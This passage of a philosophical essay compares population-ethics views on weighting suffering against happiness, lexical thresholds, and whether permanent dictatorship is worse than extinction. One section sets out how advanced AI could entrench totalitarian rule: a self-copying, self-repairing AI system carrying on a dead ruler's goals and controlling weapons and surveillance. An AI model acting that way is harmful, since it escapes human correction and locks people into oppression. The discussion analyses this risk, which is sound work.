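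Vinding's best objection to equal weight is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which he says MacAskill regards as the strongest objection to the view MacAskill favours. On the total view with k at 1, a world of ten billion people with superb lives, at +100 each, is worse than one in which ten billion people are in torment at −100 each and slightly more than two trillion others have lives barely worth living, at +1 each. Raising k to 100 only increases the number of barely happy people needed to slightly more than 101 trillion. For any finite k, enough barely happy lives can make up for the torment of billions, so anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give up the simple formula as well as equal weight.

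## Deciding whether any suffering is too bad to be outweighed

People who can't accept that enough barely happy lives would make up for the torment of billions often turn to a *lexical threshold view*, on which some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness for others can outweigh it. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which the first letter of a word takes priority over all the later ones. Milder suffering, such as a stubbed toe, can still be outweighed by happiness. Ord called the view "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", but one can hold it without being a utilitarian, since it only ranks outcomes.

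In *The weight of suffering*, a paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives the view that some suffering is too bad to be outweighed from premises that many people would readily accept. The view therefore need not rest only on a strong feeling about torture. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, but uses the argument to find out what people must believe to avoid it.

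### Mogensen's argument

In this argument, each whole life has a welfare level, with zero as the border between lives worth living and lives not worth living. T is a tortured life, far below zero, and L is a lousy life, just below zero and so almost worth living. The argument has two main premises.

- *The torture premise:* Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose that the number is ten billion.
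- *The outweighing premise:* However many good lives one adds to a population, adding enough bad lives as well makes the result worse than the original population. This holds even if the bad lives are only lousy.

Mogensen also assumes that the ranking of populations is complete and transitive, as defined in the previous section, and *separable*. Separability means that adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes which side is better.

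The argument begins by reducing ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose that a single tortured life were at least as good as some number of lousy ones, say a thousand. Adding a tortured life to both sides gives

2T ≥ 1,000L + T

where ≥ means "is at least as good as". Adding a thousand lousy lives to both sides of the original comparison gives

1,000L + T ≥ 2,000L

By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two thousand lousy ones. Repeating the step makes ten billion tortured lives at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the torture premise. The same contradiction arises for any other starting number. Since the ranking is complete, one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

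Now take any population X and add a group of good lives, Y, as large and as blissful as you like. By the outweighing premise, some number n of lousy lives would make the whole package worse than X. But one tortured life is worse than n lousy lives, so putting it in their place makes the package worse still:

X + Y + T < X + Y + nL < X

If no number of happy lives can outweigh one tortured life, a future with a single tortured life is worse than a future with no one in it, however well everyone else lives.

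On a weighted view, the argument fails at the torture premise, whatever the value of k. If a tortured life has a value of −100 and a lousy one −1, then a trillion and one lousy lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Raising k multiplies both totals by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

### What each way out costs

Transitivity is the hardest assumption to give up. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have rejected it, but Mogensen can't take that view seriously, and Broome thinks transitivity is part of what "better" means.

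Without separability, the value of adding people can depend on strangers whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. Adding a child with welfare of +20 then improves a world whose average is +10 and worsens one whose average is +30. Whether a couple should have the child would depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought it absurd that Egyptology could matter to such a decision. On the diminishing-returns view in the previous section, the value of adding people can likewise depend on happy planets too far away to reach.

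Mogensen finds it more plausible to give up completeness and hold that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. But the argument needs completeness only to get from ten billion tortured lives to one. Without it, there is still some number of tortured lives that no number of happy lives can outweigh. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, and ten billion is one in a billion billion of those.

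The doubling argument shows, without assuming that every pair of outcomes can be compared, that one tortured life is never at least as good as lousy lives, however many there are. It follows that adding one tortured life along with any number of happy ones never leaves the world at least as good as before, though the two worlds might be incomparable.

Most people who reject the torture premise accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a world of ten billion people in unbroken agony is better than a world with enough people whose lives fall just short of being worth living. It mirrors Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than ten billion superb ones. Tim Mulgan, who wrote a paper on the reverse version, found it at least as repugnant as the original, but the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson wrote that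 they couldn't see why it was repugnant.

Their reaction is easier to understand if one pictures a lousy life. It might consist of small pleasures and slightly more numerous small discomforts, and feel almost the same as a life barely worth living. Comparing a trillion such lives with ten billion lives of agony requires adding up a trillion tiny deficits, and people are bad at imagining sums like that. Critics of lexical views call this failing scope neglect, the tendency to disregard how many beings a problem affects. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, contrasts it with "intensity neglect", a failure to grasp how bad extreme suffering is. People are prone to both failings, so neither side can settle the matter by pointing to the other side's failing.

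One can also say that a vast number of lousy lives is neither better nor worse than ten billion tortured ones. If adding a life not worth living always makes the world worse, this position requires giving up completeness, the assumption that of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Giving it up doesn't help much, because creating enough tortured lives would still never be an improvement, no matter how much bliss came with them.

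The remaining option is to reject the outweighing premise and hold that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of lousy ones. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. It gives each life two scores, one for how the life goes in deep and important respects, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for more trivial pleasures and pains. The theory ranks populations by their total deep score and uses the total trivial score only to break ties.

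Suppose an excellent life scores (10, 50), a lousy one (0, −1) and a tortured one (−100, −50), with the deep score first. One excellent life and a trillion lousy ones have a deep total of 10, so together they are better than an empty future at (0, 0). Ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, as the torture premise requires. But eleven excellent lives can make up for one tortured life, because 110 is more than 100. No number of barely happy lives can, since their deep score is zero. The theory therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the reverse of the Repugnant Conclusion, and the conclusion of Mogensen's argument. Jacob Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a version in which a difference in deep respects takes absolute priority only if it is large enough.

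Rejecting the outweighing premise implies that a single excellent life could justify a trillion lives not worth living. Mogensen expects people to have less settled opinions about this than about the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, so it may be the easiest implication to accept. Whether one accepts the premise also affects how one judges the world today. There are about 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish, and a cod may leave a million young, almost none of which survive to breed. If such short and simple lives are bad, they may be only barely bad. If the premise is true, there could still be enough of them to outweigh every good human life. An optimist who rejects it can say that the best human lives count for more, however many small animals there are.

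This escape doesn't help people whose objection to the threshold view is that it requires a line between kinds of suffering. Lexical total utilitarianism also needs a line, between deep goods and trivial ones, and under the torture premise, agony is already worse than any quantity of something milder. Their most natural way out is to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

### Omelas and the direct judgement about torture

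Some people think the threshold view needs no argument because some suffering obviously outweighs any happiness. The usual test of this intuition is Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*. Omelas is a city of joyful and generous people whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, who lives in a cellar room, starving and covered in sores. If anyone brought the child out and cleaned and fed it, the city's prosperity and beauty would be destroyed that same day. All the citizens eventually learn about the child, and most come to accept the arrangement, but now and then one leaves the city alone and never returns.

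Many readers hope that they would leave too. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld takes a similar reaction to an older case from William James as support for a threshold. In that case, millions live in permanent happiness on the condition that one distant "lost soul" lives in lonely torture.

Mogensen instead thinks people sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child by using its misery to make everyone else happy. One can think this without having any opinion about which world is better. Walking away also does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as an attempt to improve the outcome. James's wording fits this reading, since he calls it hideous to enjoy a happiness "deliberately accepted as the fruit of such a bargain".

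Mogensen then changes the case to remove the wrong done to the child. The child now lives in a faraway country, and Omelas's happiness does not depend on the child's suffering, but rescuing the child would use up everything that makes the city good. Mogensen no longer feels that the suffering must end whatever the city would lose. Mayerfeld says he still has the intuition when the suffering is not a means to anyone's happiness.

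Vinding has two objections to this test. He writes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that the child's life, though horrible, is far from the worst a mind can suffer, so a supporter of the threshold view could agree with Mogensen about Omelas and set the threshold at worse suffering. He also thinks that asking about destroying a city introduces other evils and a bias towards the status quo. It would be fairer to start from nothing and ask whether to create the city and the child together. That question is better, but people who disagreed about Omelas may well disagree about it too.

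In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp considers an hour of severe torture by electric shock, which one victim in Chechnya compared to having every bone in the body broken at once. Crisp claims that it is as reasonable to think no amount of pleasure, achievement or beauty could make up for that hour as to think some amount could. He adds that most people who make this judgement have never experienced such pain, and that even those who have may not remember it well. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had excruciating pain from a tumour, reported that she remembered the pain had occurred but not how it felt.

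Crisp also discusses "the problem of division." It seems reasonable to choose a painless death over an hour of torture followed by as many happy years as one likes. But it looks like a mistake to refuse an enormously long and happy life because it contains 3,600 separate seconds of torture, spread thinly across it, even though they add up to an hour. The best reply is that the terror and despair of torture take time to unfold, so an isolated second is much less than 1/3,600th as bad as the hour. Anyone who defends the first choice must then say how long an episode has to last before nothing can outweigh it, and Crisp admits that he simply stipulated an hour.

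Mogensen's threshold applies to whole lives, so a life that includes an hour of torture could still be far above it. Richard Ryder also gives priority to severe suffering. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, he holds that a person's pleasure can make up for their own suffering but never for another person's.

### Ord's objections and the sharp line

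Ord objects to the stricter forms of negative utilitarianism before he reaches the threshold view. He imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its inhabitants with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. People who give happiness no value have no reason to prevent this. Those who value happiness but give any suffering, however small, priority over it would have to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes if that were needed to stop one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn.

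In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding replies that talk of losing and reducing makes readers imagine a disappointment that nobody in the example feels. He would instead compare two worlds created from nothing, one full of bliss and one full of people who are never bothered by anything, and he doubts that choosing the untroubled world would be wrong. Even then, many people would probably choose the blissful one. Participants in the survey by Caviola and colleagues thought that adding an extremely happy person improved even an empty world.

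The threshold view gives the ordinary answer in both of Ord's cases, because a thorn prick is far below the threshold. Ord objects that the threshold has to be somewhere. Pains could be arranged in a long series from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a 2021 EA Forum post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives the example of scalding water cooled until it is only slightly unpleasant. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. With a hundred steps and a factor of ten at each, agony would be 10¹⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, and enough pinpricks could still match it. If a happy year can make up for a pinprick, enough happy years could then make up for agony.

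Ord concludes that anyone who believes in a threshold must accept one of three strange claims: that a barely noticeable increase in pain can make it infinitely worse, that one more pinprick can make a set of pinpricks infinitely worse, or that happiness can add only a limited amount of value.

Knutsson (2016), in an earlier reply to Ord, rejects the word "infinitely" because someone with a lexical view only has to say that some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains, without putting a number on either. Vinding adds that Ord treats the badness of pains as ordinary numbers that can be summed, which people with lexical views deny.

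This reply doesn't go far enough, because the objection works without numbers. Suppose that for any amount of any pain in the series, some amount of the next milder pain would be worse. Then some number of slightly milder agonies is worse than one extreme agony, some larger number of still milder pains is worse than that, and so on down to pinpricks. By transitivity, enough pinpricks are worse than agony. To avoid this result, one has to deny the assumption for some pair of neighboring pains that people can hardly tell apart.

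But the failure need not happen at a precise point. Crisp compares agony with baldness. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but a man with no hair is clearly bald. Similarly, we know that an hour of torture is agonising and an hour with a sore hangnail is not, even if no exact voltage separates agony from lesser pain. Knutsson and Vinding also favour thresholds without sharp edges. On such a view, for some pains in the middle of the series, it is neither definitely true that enough of the milder pain would be worse nor definitely true that no amount would be.

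That is a good answer to the charge of absurd precision, though it leaves some hard choices unresolved. If the pains in the middle are truly incomparable, we must also give up completeness, and Mogensen's argument then supports only the weaker result about large numbers of tortured lives. Lexical views also have difficulty with tiny chances of suffering beyond the threshold.

Another reply is to accept a limit on the value of happiness. Knutsson suggests, in a passage Bentham's Bulldog quotes, that happiness might have diminishing returns. If its total value approached 100 but never reached it, suffering worth −150 would outweigh any amount of happiness, and no tiny increase in pain would make an enormous difference. But if pains add up in the usual way, enough pinpricks would also reach −150, so this view gives torture no special status. Like other diminishing-returns views, it also conflicts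 with separability.

Ord's main objection is that every kind of negative utilitarianism, not only the weighted view, conflicts with people's judgements of their own lives. People accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. If everyone wanted to accept five units of suffering in return for ten of happiness, someone who gives suffering ten times the weight would have to call the result worse. A threshold view has the same problem whenever people accept suffering beyond the threshold.

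Vinding doubts that pleasure at one moment can outweigh intense suffering at another, even within a single life, so he denies that such a trade is clearly in anyone's interest. He also reverses the example. If everyone refused intense suffering in exchange for what a classical utilitarian counts as a greater amount of pleasure, the classical utilitarian would disagree with them all. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that both sides sometimes have to overrule people's choices about their own lives. Mogensen's version of the threshold view largely avoids the problem because it concerns how a life goes as a whole. Someone who endures terrible pain and still has a good life has not lived a tortured life in his sense.

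### Comparing repugnant conclusions

Johan Gustafsson accepts that many standard counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have equally bad counterparts for classical utilitarianism, but in *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022) he tries to find one that doesn't. In one outcome, each person enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else spends a century feeling neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian who adds up pain must choose the torture once there are more than a trillion people.

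People with a threshold view would not choose a century of torture to prevent any number of pinpricks, because they think no number of pinpricks is as bad. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding argues that classical utilitarians avoid choosing the torture only because the example happens to include bliss. If everyone instead had a neutral century followed by a pinprick, they too would choose the torture.

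He also offers a counterexample to classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone lives a century that is neither good nor bad. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure, and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, a classical utilitarian must choose the second outcome, because the tiny pleasures add up to outweigh the one person's century of torture. Gustafsson responds to a similar case by arguing that people who find the choice wrong are imagining pleasures too weak to match the pains. Vinding objects that this assumes matching pleasures can cancel out pains, which is the point in dispute. He also cites a small informal survey in which about 45% of 99 people said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

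The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* adds another pair of cases. The first is a choice between a vast paradise in which each person has one slight pain and a world containing only a small hell. The second is a choice about whether to add a small hell to a paradise so that the people in the paradise enjoy 100 units of pleasure instead of 99 for a brief moment. The table shows what people with three different views would choose in these and two other cases, if the populations are large enough.

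| Options | Classical utilitarian | Negative utilitarian who adds up all pain | Someone with a threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradise with one slight pain each, or a small hell | Paradise | Small hell | Paradise |
| Add a small hell to perfect a paradise, or leave it alone | Add the hell | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| Ten billion superb lives, or ten billion in torment plus barely happy lives | Torment plus barely happy lives | Superb lives | Superb lives |
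| Bliss for all plus one brief pain just over the threshold, or a century of pain just under it for all | Bliss | Bliss | Century of pain |

Vinding thinks that adding a hell to perfect a paradise is more repugnant than preferring a small hell to a flawed paradise, because the flawed paradise contains vast numbers of moments of real suffering, while nobody in the other paradise suffers until someone adds the hell. He also warns that a pinprick during great joy might only lower someone's pleasure from 100 to 90. The example requires a moment that is bad overall, like a −1 in a row of +100s, which may be worse than readers imagine. These are reasonable points about which conclusion is worse, but Vinding still finds choosing the small hell unacceptable and takes this as a reason to adopt a lexical view.

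The last row of the table is Gustafsson's counterexample to threshold views. Someone with a sharp threshold must prefer a century of nearly severe pain for everyone to a century of bliss in which one person has the briefest, mildest pain that counts as severe. Vinding replies that the example looks less absurd if the threshold falls between mere discomfort and genuine pain, because everyone in the worse-looking outcome then suffers only discomfort. But with a threshold that low, one brief and fairly mild pain outweighs any amount of bliss, which is close to the strict view the threshold was meant to improve on. If the threshold is at extreme agony instead, the preferred outcome is a century of almost extreme agony for everyone.

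Vinding also replies that the example doesn't apply to a blurry threshold, since no pain is then the mildest that counts as severe. That avoids the dilemma, but only by leaving some comparisons undecided. Suppose the choice is between one person having a moment of pain from the middle of the series and everyone having a century of very slightly milder pain. Most people would say at once that the century is worse, but someone with a blurry threshold may be unable to agree.

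## Ranking particular futures against an empty one

Exchange ratios and thresholds start to matter when people use them to rank particular futures. Lukas Gloor compares four, and assumes for simplicity that they all last equally long:

- *Business as usual:* Life on Earth goes on as it is now, and as far as anyone knows there is no suffering anywhere else. Some people remain in extreme poverty, factory farms stay open and most wild animals die before they can breed.
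- *Astronomical suffering:* Space colonisation produces a vast number of sentient beings with little or no happiness. Ninety per cent of them suffer at medium intensity, and 10% suffer strongly or unbearably.
- *Small paradise:* Nobody suffers, and everyone on Earth is always happy, at times happier than present technology allows.
- *Astronomical paradise:* The same is true across as many galaxies as possible.

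Gloor uses business as usual mainly as a reference point, since he doubts humanity could stay as it is for so long. He suspects a small paradise would also be unstable, because keeping one intact for millions of years might take technology advanced enough to build a huge one.

People who rank these futures by how their inhabitants fare mostly agree on the order. They put astronomical suffering last and rank both paradises at least as high as business as usual. They disagree far more about how much better one future is than another, and those differences determine which futures are most worth preventing or bringing about.

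### Where the largest gap lies

Suppose a blissful life is worth +1, a life of medium suffering −0.3 and a life of strong suffering −1, and that an astronomical population is a billion times as large as Earth's. If the small paradise scores 1, the astronomical paradise scores a billion and business as usual scores near zero. In the future of astronomical suffering, the average life is worth −0.37, so that future scores −0.37k billion when suffering is multiplied by the exchange ratio k.

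For a classical utilitarian, business as usual is a billion units below the astronomical paradise but only 370 million above astronomical suffering. The gaps are equal when k is about 2.7. When k is 10, the gap to astronomical suffering is 3.7 times the gap to the astronomical paradise. For a strict negative utilitarian, the gap to paradise is tiny, because the two paradises both score zero and business as usual is only slightly below them.

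These figures are illustrative, and changing them can greatly shift the value of k at which the gaps are equal. If medium suffering is only −0.1, that value rises to about 5.3. If artificial minds could suffer ten times as intensely as anyone can be happy, so that strong suffering is −10, it falls to about 0.8, and even a classical utilitarian would find the gap at the bottom larger.

Gloor shows what the gaps mean in practice with an example in which 10% of futures are business as usual and 10% involve astronomical suffering. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. Another would cut the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9%. If business as usual contains one unit of suffering, the first project prevents an expected 0.1 units and the second 3.7 million.

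That comparison counts only suffering. If the first project created astronomical paradises, it would also add an expected 100 million units of happiness, and someone who values happiness would prefer the second project only if their k were above about 27. Gloor's conclusion that suffering-focused altruists should work on preventing dystopias therefore holds easily for someone who cares only about suffering. For someone with a moderate k, whether it holds depends on how likely each future is and how easily anyone can change that likelihood.

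### Break-even points

A large gap between two futures doesn't show that either is worse than an empty one, since both might score above zero. Of Gloor's four futures, business as usual is the hardest to compare with an empty one. Suppose that eight billion people have lives at +0.3 and 25 billion farmed animals have lives at −0.1. Total happiness is 2.4 billion and total suffering is 2.5 billion, so the world is better than an empty one only if k, the weight on suffering, is below 0.96. If the animals' lives are at −0.01 instead, the break-even k is 9.6. Wild animals, if counted, could outweigh both groups.

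Most realistic futures would also be mixed. Gloor describes a *flawed paradise* in which most lives are happy but 1% are in constant misery. Upside-focused people would rank it close to the astronomical paradise. Gloor expects weakly downside-focused people to rank it about equal to business as usual, and strongly downside-focused people to rank it far down the scale toward astronomical suffering.

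If the happy lives are at +1 and the miserable ones at −1, the future averages 0.99 units of happiness and 0.01 units of suffering per life. It is better than an empty future only if k is below 99.

A permanent dictatorship might be a world in which 99% of people have drab, fearful lives that are still slightly good, at +0.1, and 1% are in camps at −1. Such a world contains as much misery as the flawed paradise but a tenth of the happiness, so the break-even k is 9.9. Changing the assumptions changes the answer:

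| Future | Happiness per life | Suffering per life | Better than an empty future if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed paradise, 1% at −1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Flawed paradise, 1% at −10 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Dictatorship, subjects at +0.1, 1% in camps | 0.099 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Dictatorship, subjects at +0.3, 1% in camps | 0.297 | 0.01 | 29.7 |
| Dictatorship, subjects at +0.02, 1% in camps | 0.0198 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
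| Dictatorship, subjects at +0.1, 0.1% in camps | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 99.9 |
| Dictatorship, subjects at +0.1, 10% in camps | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dictatorship, subjects at −0.02, 1% in camps | 0 | 0.0298 | Never better |

The lives of a dictatorship's ordinary subjects matter as much to the sum as its camps do. If those lives fall from +0.02 to −0.02, the dictatorship goes from tolerable at a k of 1 to worse than an empty future at any k. Few people living such a life could tell which of the two it was. The share of victims can also be far higher than 1%. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and a regime that kept a quarter of its people in camps would be worse than an empty future even for someone who gave suffering a third of the weight of happiness.

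The next table compares four futures with an empty one under the main views. It uses the first set of figures for the flawed paradise and the dictatorship, and assumes that a life at −1 is beyond the threshold on a lexical threshold view.

| View | Flawless paradise | Flawed paradise | Permanent dictatorship | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian, k = 1 | Better | Better | Better | Worse |
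| Weighted, k = 10 | Better | Better | Slightly worse | Worse |
| Weighted, k = 100 | Better | Slightly worse | Worse | Worse |
| Lexical threshold | Better | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| The Asymmetry | No better | No better, perhaps worse | No better, perhaps worse | Worse |
| Strict negative utilitarian | Equal | Worse | Worse | Worse |

All the views agree that a future of astronomical suffering is worse than an empty one. The weighted views disagree only about the two mixed futures. The lexical threshold view treats those two alike, even though one is a paradise for 99% of its people and the other is a police state, because each contains some lives beyond the threshold.

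### What permanence changes

On any view that simply adds up happiness and weighted suffering, whether a dictatorship is worse than extinction depends on the value of the average life under it, not on whether the regime can be ended. If that average is positive, more such lives make the total larger, and if it is negative, they make the total more negative.

Suppose the regime rules ten billion people who live for eighty years each, or 125 billion lives every thousand years. For someone with a k of 5, the average life in the dictatorship is worth 0.099 − 0.05, or +0.049, so a thousand years of the regime scores about +6 billion and a million years about +6 trillion. For someone with a k of 20, the average life is worth −0.101, and the same periods score about −13 billion and −13 trillion. Entrenchment moves each total further from zero but doesn't change its sign.

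The first person has good reason to dread the dictatorship but should still prefer it to an empty future. Like the stagnant world described earlier, the dictatorship is nearly as great a loss as extinction, because a flawless future of the same size would score about twenty times as much.

Diminishing returns to happiness are an exception, because they can make a long regime worse than a short one with the same mix of happiness and suffering. Suppose again that happiness counts as its square root, and that each century of the dictatorship contains 9.9 units of happiness and one of suffering. After one century, the dictatorship scores about 3.1 − 1 = +2.1. After ten, it scores about 9.95 − 10, just below zero, and the score keeps falling. The point at which the score drops below zero depends on the choice of units, but anyone with such values has reason to think that a regime that starts out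 better than an empty future can become worse than one if it lasts forever.

It also matters whether the regime is permanent or only very long. In a 2008 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. Something better could still follow a thousand-year regime. If everyone under it is at −1 and a free civilisation of the same size then lasts for a million years, the whole history is better than an empty one, even with k at 100, as long as the later lives average more than +0.1. On a lexical threshold view, though, nothing that came afterwards could make up for the thousand years.

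### Why writers rank permanent totalitarianism with extinction

In the same post, Caplan argued that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to the "greater threat of totalitarianism". In the chapter he was summarising, he suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists both extinction and a repressive global regime as existential risks, but does not rank one as worse. Bostrom has also used the term "hyper-existential catastrophe" for outcomes involving vast suffering, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk.

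Toby Ord counts "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential risk because future generations would lose the chance of a good future. In an early version of a profile, the careers charity 80,000 Hours reasoned from this that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or possibly worse. The current version, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, makes the same comparison and describes millions or billions of people stuck in a terrible situation with little hope of recovery. The charity's separate article on s-risks gives a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship as an example of an outcome worse than extinction, and adds that s-risk researchers often worry about even worse outcomes.

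These writers combine several reasons for ranking a dictatorship so low, and the weakest is the loss of any chance of recovery. An empty future has no chance of recovery either, so this loss can make permanent dictatorship about as bad as extinction, but not worse. It counts for more if the subjects despair because they know that nothing will ever change, but that despair belongs in the estimate of their welfare.

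Lost liberty could give the dictatorship a negative value if being unfree harms people even when they don't feel it. If unfreedom lowers the value of every life by 0.15, subjects at +0.1 fall to −0.05, and the regime is worse than an empty future at any k. But this assumes that an unfree life can be worse than no life, not just much less good than a free one. Few people think that medieval serfs would have been better off unborn because they were serfs. Someone who thinks lives like theirs are worth living needs a further reason to think the lives of a dictator's subjects are not.

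The most serious reason is that a regime may use cruelty as policy. Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) argues that twentieth-century totalitarian governments, which killed over 100 million civilians, needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. If Caplan is right, a world regime with no rivals might be just as cruel as a regime with many, because it might never finish remaking people. Such cruelty raises the share of lives at −1 and perhaps makes them worse than −1, and the table of break-even points shows how quickly that changes the ranking.

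### Why the ranking may be too harsh

Most subjects of a dictatorship may still have lives worth living. People under terrible governments have friends, children, jokes and work they care about, and most of them want to go on living. That desire is limited evidence, since a person can want to continue a life that it would have been better not to start. Still, the evidence makes a small positive value for ordinary subjects' lives at least as reasonable as a small negative one.

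80,000 Hours also points out that regimes sometimes liberalise or collapse after a particularly oppressive leader dies or steps down, as the Soviet Union did a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. An entrenched dystopia can't collapse, by definition, but its rulers might close the camps while keeping their power. If the share of people in camps fell from 10% to 0.1% after the first century, a million-year regime would have the lower share for nearly all of its duration, and the break-even k would be close to 100 instead of 0.9.

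The hope that a dictatorship will improve is weakest for permanent regimes, where improvement matters most, because the methods that could make a regime permanent might also prevent it from softening. A regime that depends on people changes as they do, but one that depends on an AI with fixed goals might never relax.

Who would live under the regime is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of a "digital totalitarianism", in which a state denies protection to AI systems that can suffer and uses them to advance its own aims. Suppose the dictatorship rules ten billion people with the original figures and a trillion machine minds at −0.01 each. The machines then account for almost all the suffering, and the break-even k falls from 9.9 to about 0.1. If the machine minds were at +0.01 instead, k would rise to about 110. A judgement about permanent dictatorship that considers only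 its human subjects could therefore be too favourable or too harsh.

### Whether a regime could last indefinitely

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years and the Communists ruled Russia for just over seventy, while the Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s. 80,000 Hours attributes the downfall of such regimes to three forces. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Political rivals or popular movements have undermined others. The death or retirement of leaders has also weakened regimes, and attempts to avoid death have failed so far. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality that probably contained poisons such as lead, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

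Advanced AI might weaken all three forces. A state with much better AI than its rivals could gain enough of a military lead to conquer them or make them give in without a war. At home, surveillance and lie detection could expose conspirators early, and autonomous weapons would replace soldiers, who have sometimes refused to carry out a tyrant's orders. A ruler could then direct an AI system to keep pursuing the regime's goals after the ruler's death. The system could keep many copies of itself, repair them with error-correcting software and move to new hardware as the old wore out. Allan Dafoe's research agenda on AI governance lists "robust totalitarianism" based on such technologies as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI.

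The evidence for permanence is mostly reasoning about what technology might allow, since no one has tried it. The argument about succession has a gap. Error correction can keep a system's code the same for a very long time, but the same code may behave differently in circumstances its makers never imagined. A dictator would need to be confident that the AI would interpret orders correctly a thousand years later, and would need to trust it with the army. New technology can also help the opposition, for instance by making it easier to share information. 80,000 Hours guesses that entrenchment has a 25% chance of becoming technically possible over about the next century, and that a leader or group who then tried it would have a 5% chance of succeeding.

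Some people object that an oppressed species could evolve a greater ability to resist over tens of thousands of generations. That might rule out a literally permanent regime, but even ten thousand human generations last about 250,000 years, over three thousand times as long as Communist rule in Russia. A regime that controlled who had children could also breed for obedience. For ranking futures, a 250,000-year dictatorship is close enough to permanent unless something much larger and better follows it.

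### How the public judges dystopia and extinction

Survey researchers have often asked about dystopia and extinction separately, which makes it hard to tell which one people think is worse. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters about 18 risks from advanced AI. Participants rated how likely each risk was, then rated its impact on a 100-point scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The dystopia question described an AI that displaces the world's governments and imposes rule that most of humanity finds unacceptable, perhaps with constant surveillance, extreme poverty or a ban on religion.

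People who thought the dystopia would have a severe impact tended to think the same of extinction. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell in perfect step. But a correlation doesn't show which rating was higher. "Catastrophic" was also the top of the scale, so someone who thought both outcomes were catastrophic couldn't rate one as worse. And the question gave no duration for the AI's rule.

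*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, reports estimates of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These estimates don't separate the two outcomes, and the question's wording already presents them as similarly severe.

A Cold War poll came closer to a direct choice. During a crisis over Berlin, Gallup asked people in Britain whether they would rather be "Red than dead". Time reported that 31% chose Communist rule, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, so they understood choosing war as something close to choosing death. About 60% of those who answered preferred to live under the dictatorship. But they were choosing for themselves and their families, the dictatorship they had in mind was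 a real one that might end, and Time itself called the question loaded. The result is evidence that many people expect life under a dictator to be worth continuing, but it doesn't show whether they think such a life is worth creating.

Several studies have asked about extinction in more detail. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from none to 80%. The results depended heavily on what the researchers told them about the future:

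| Sample | No extra information | Reminder of the long-term future | Description of a future utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |

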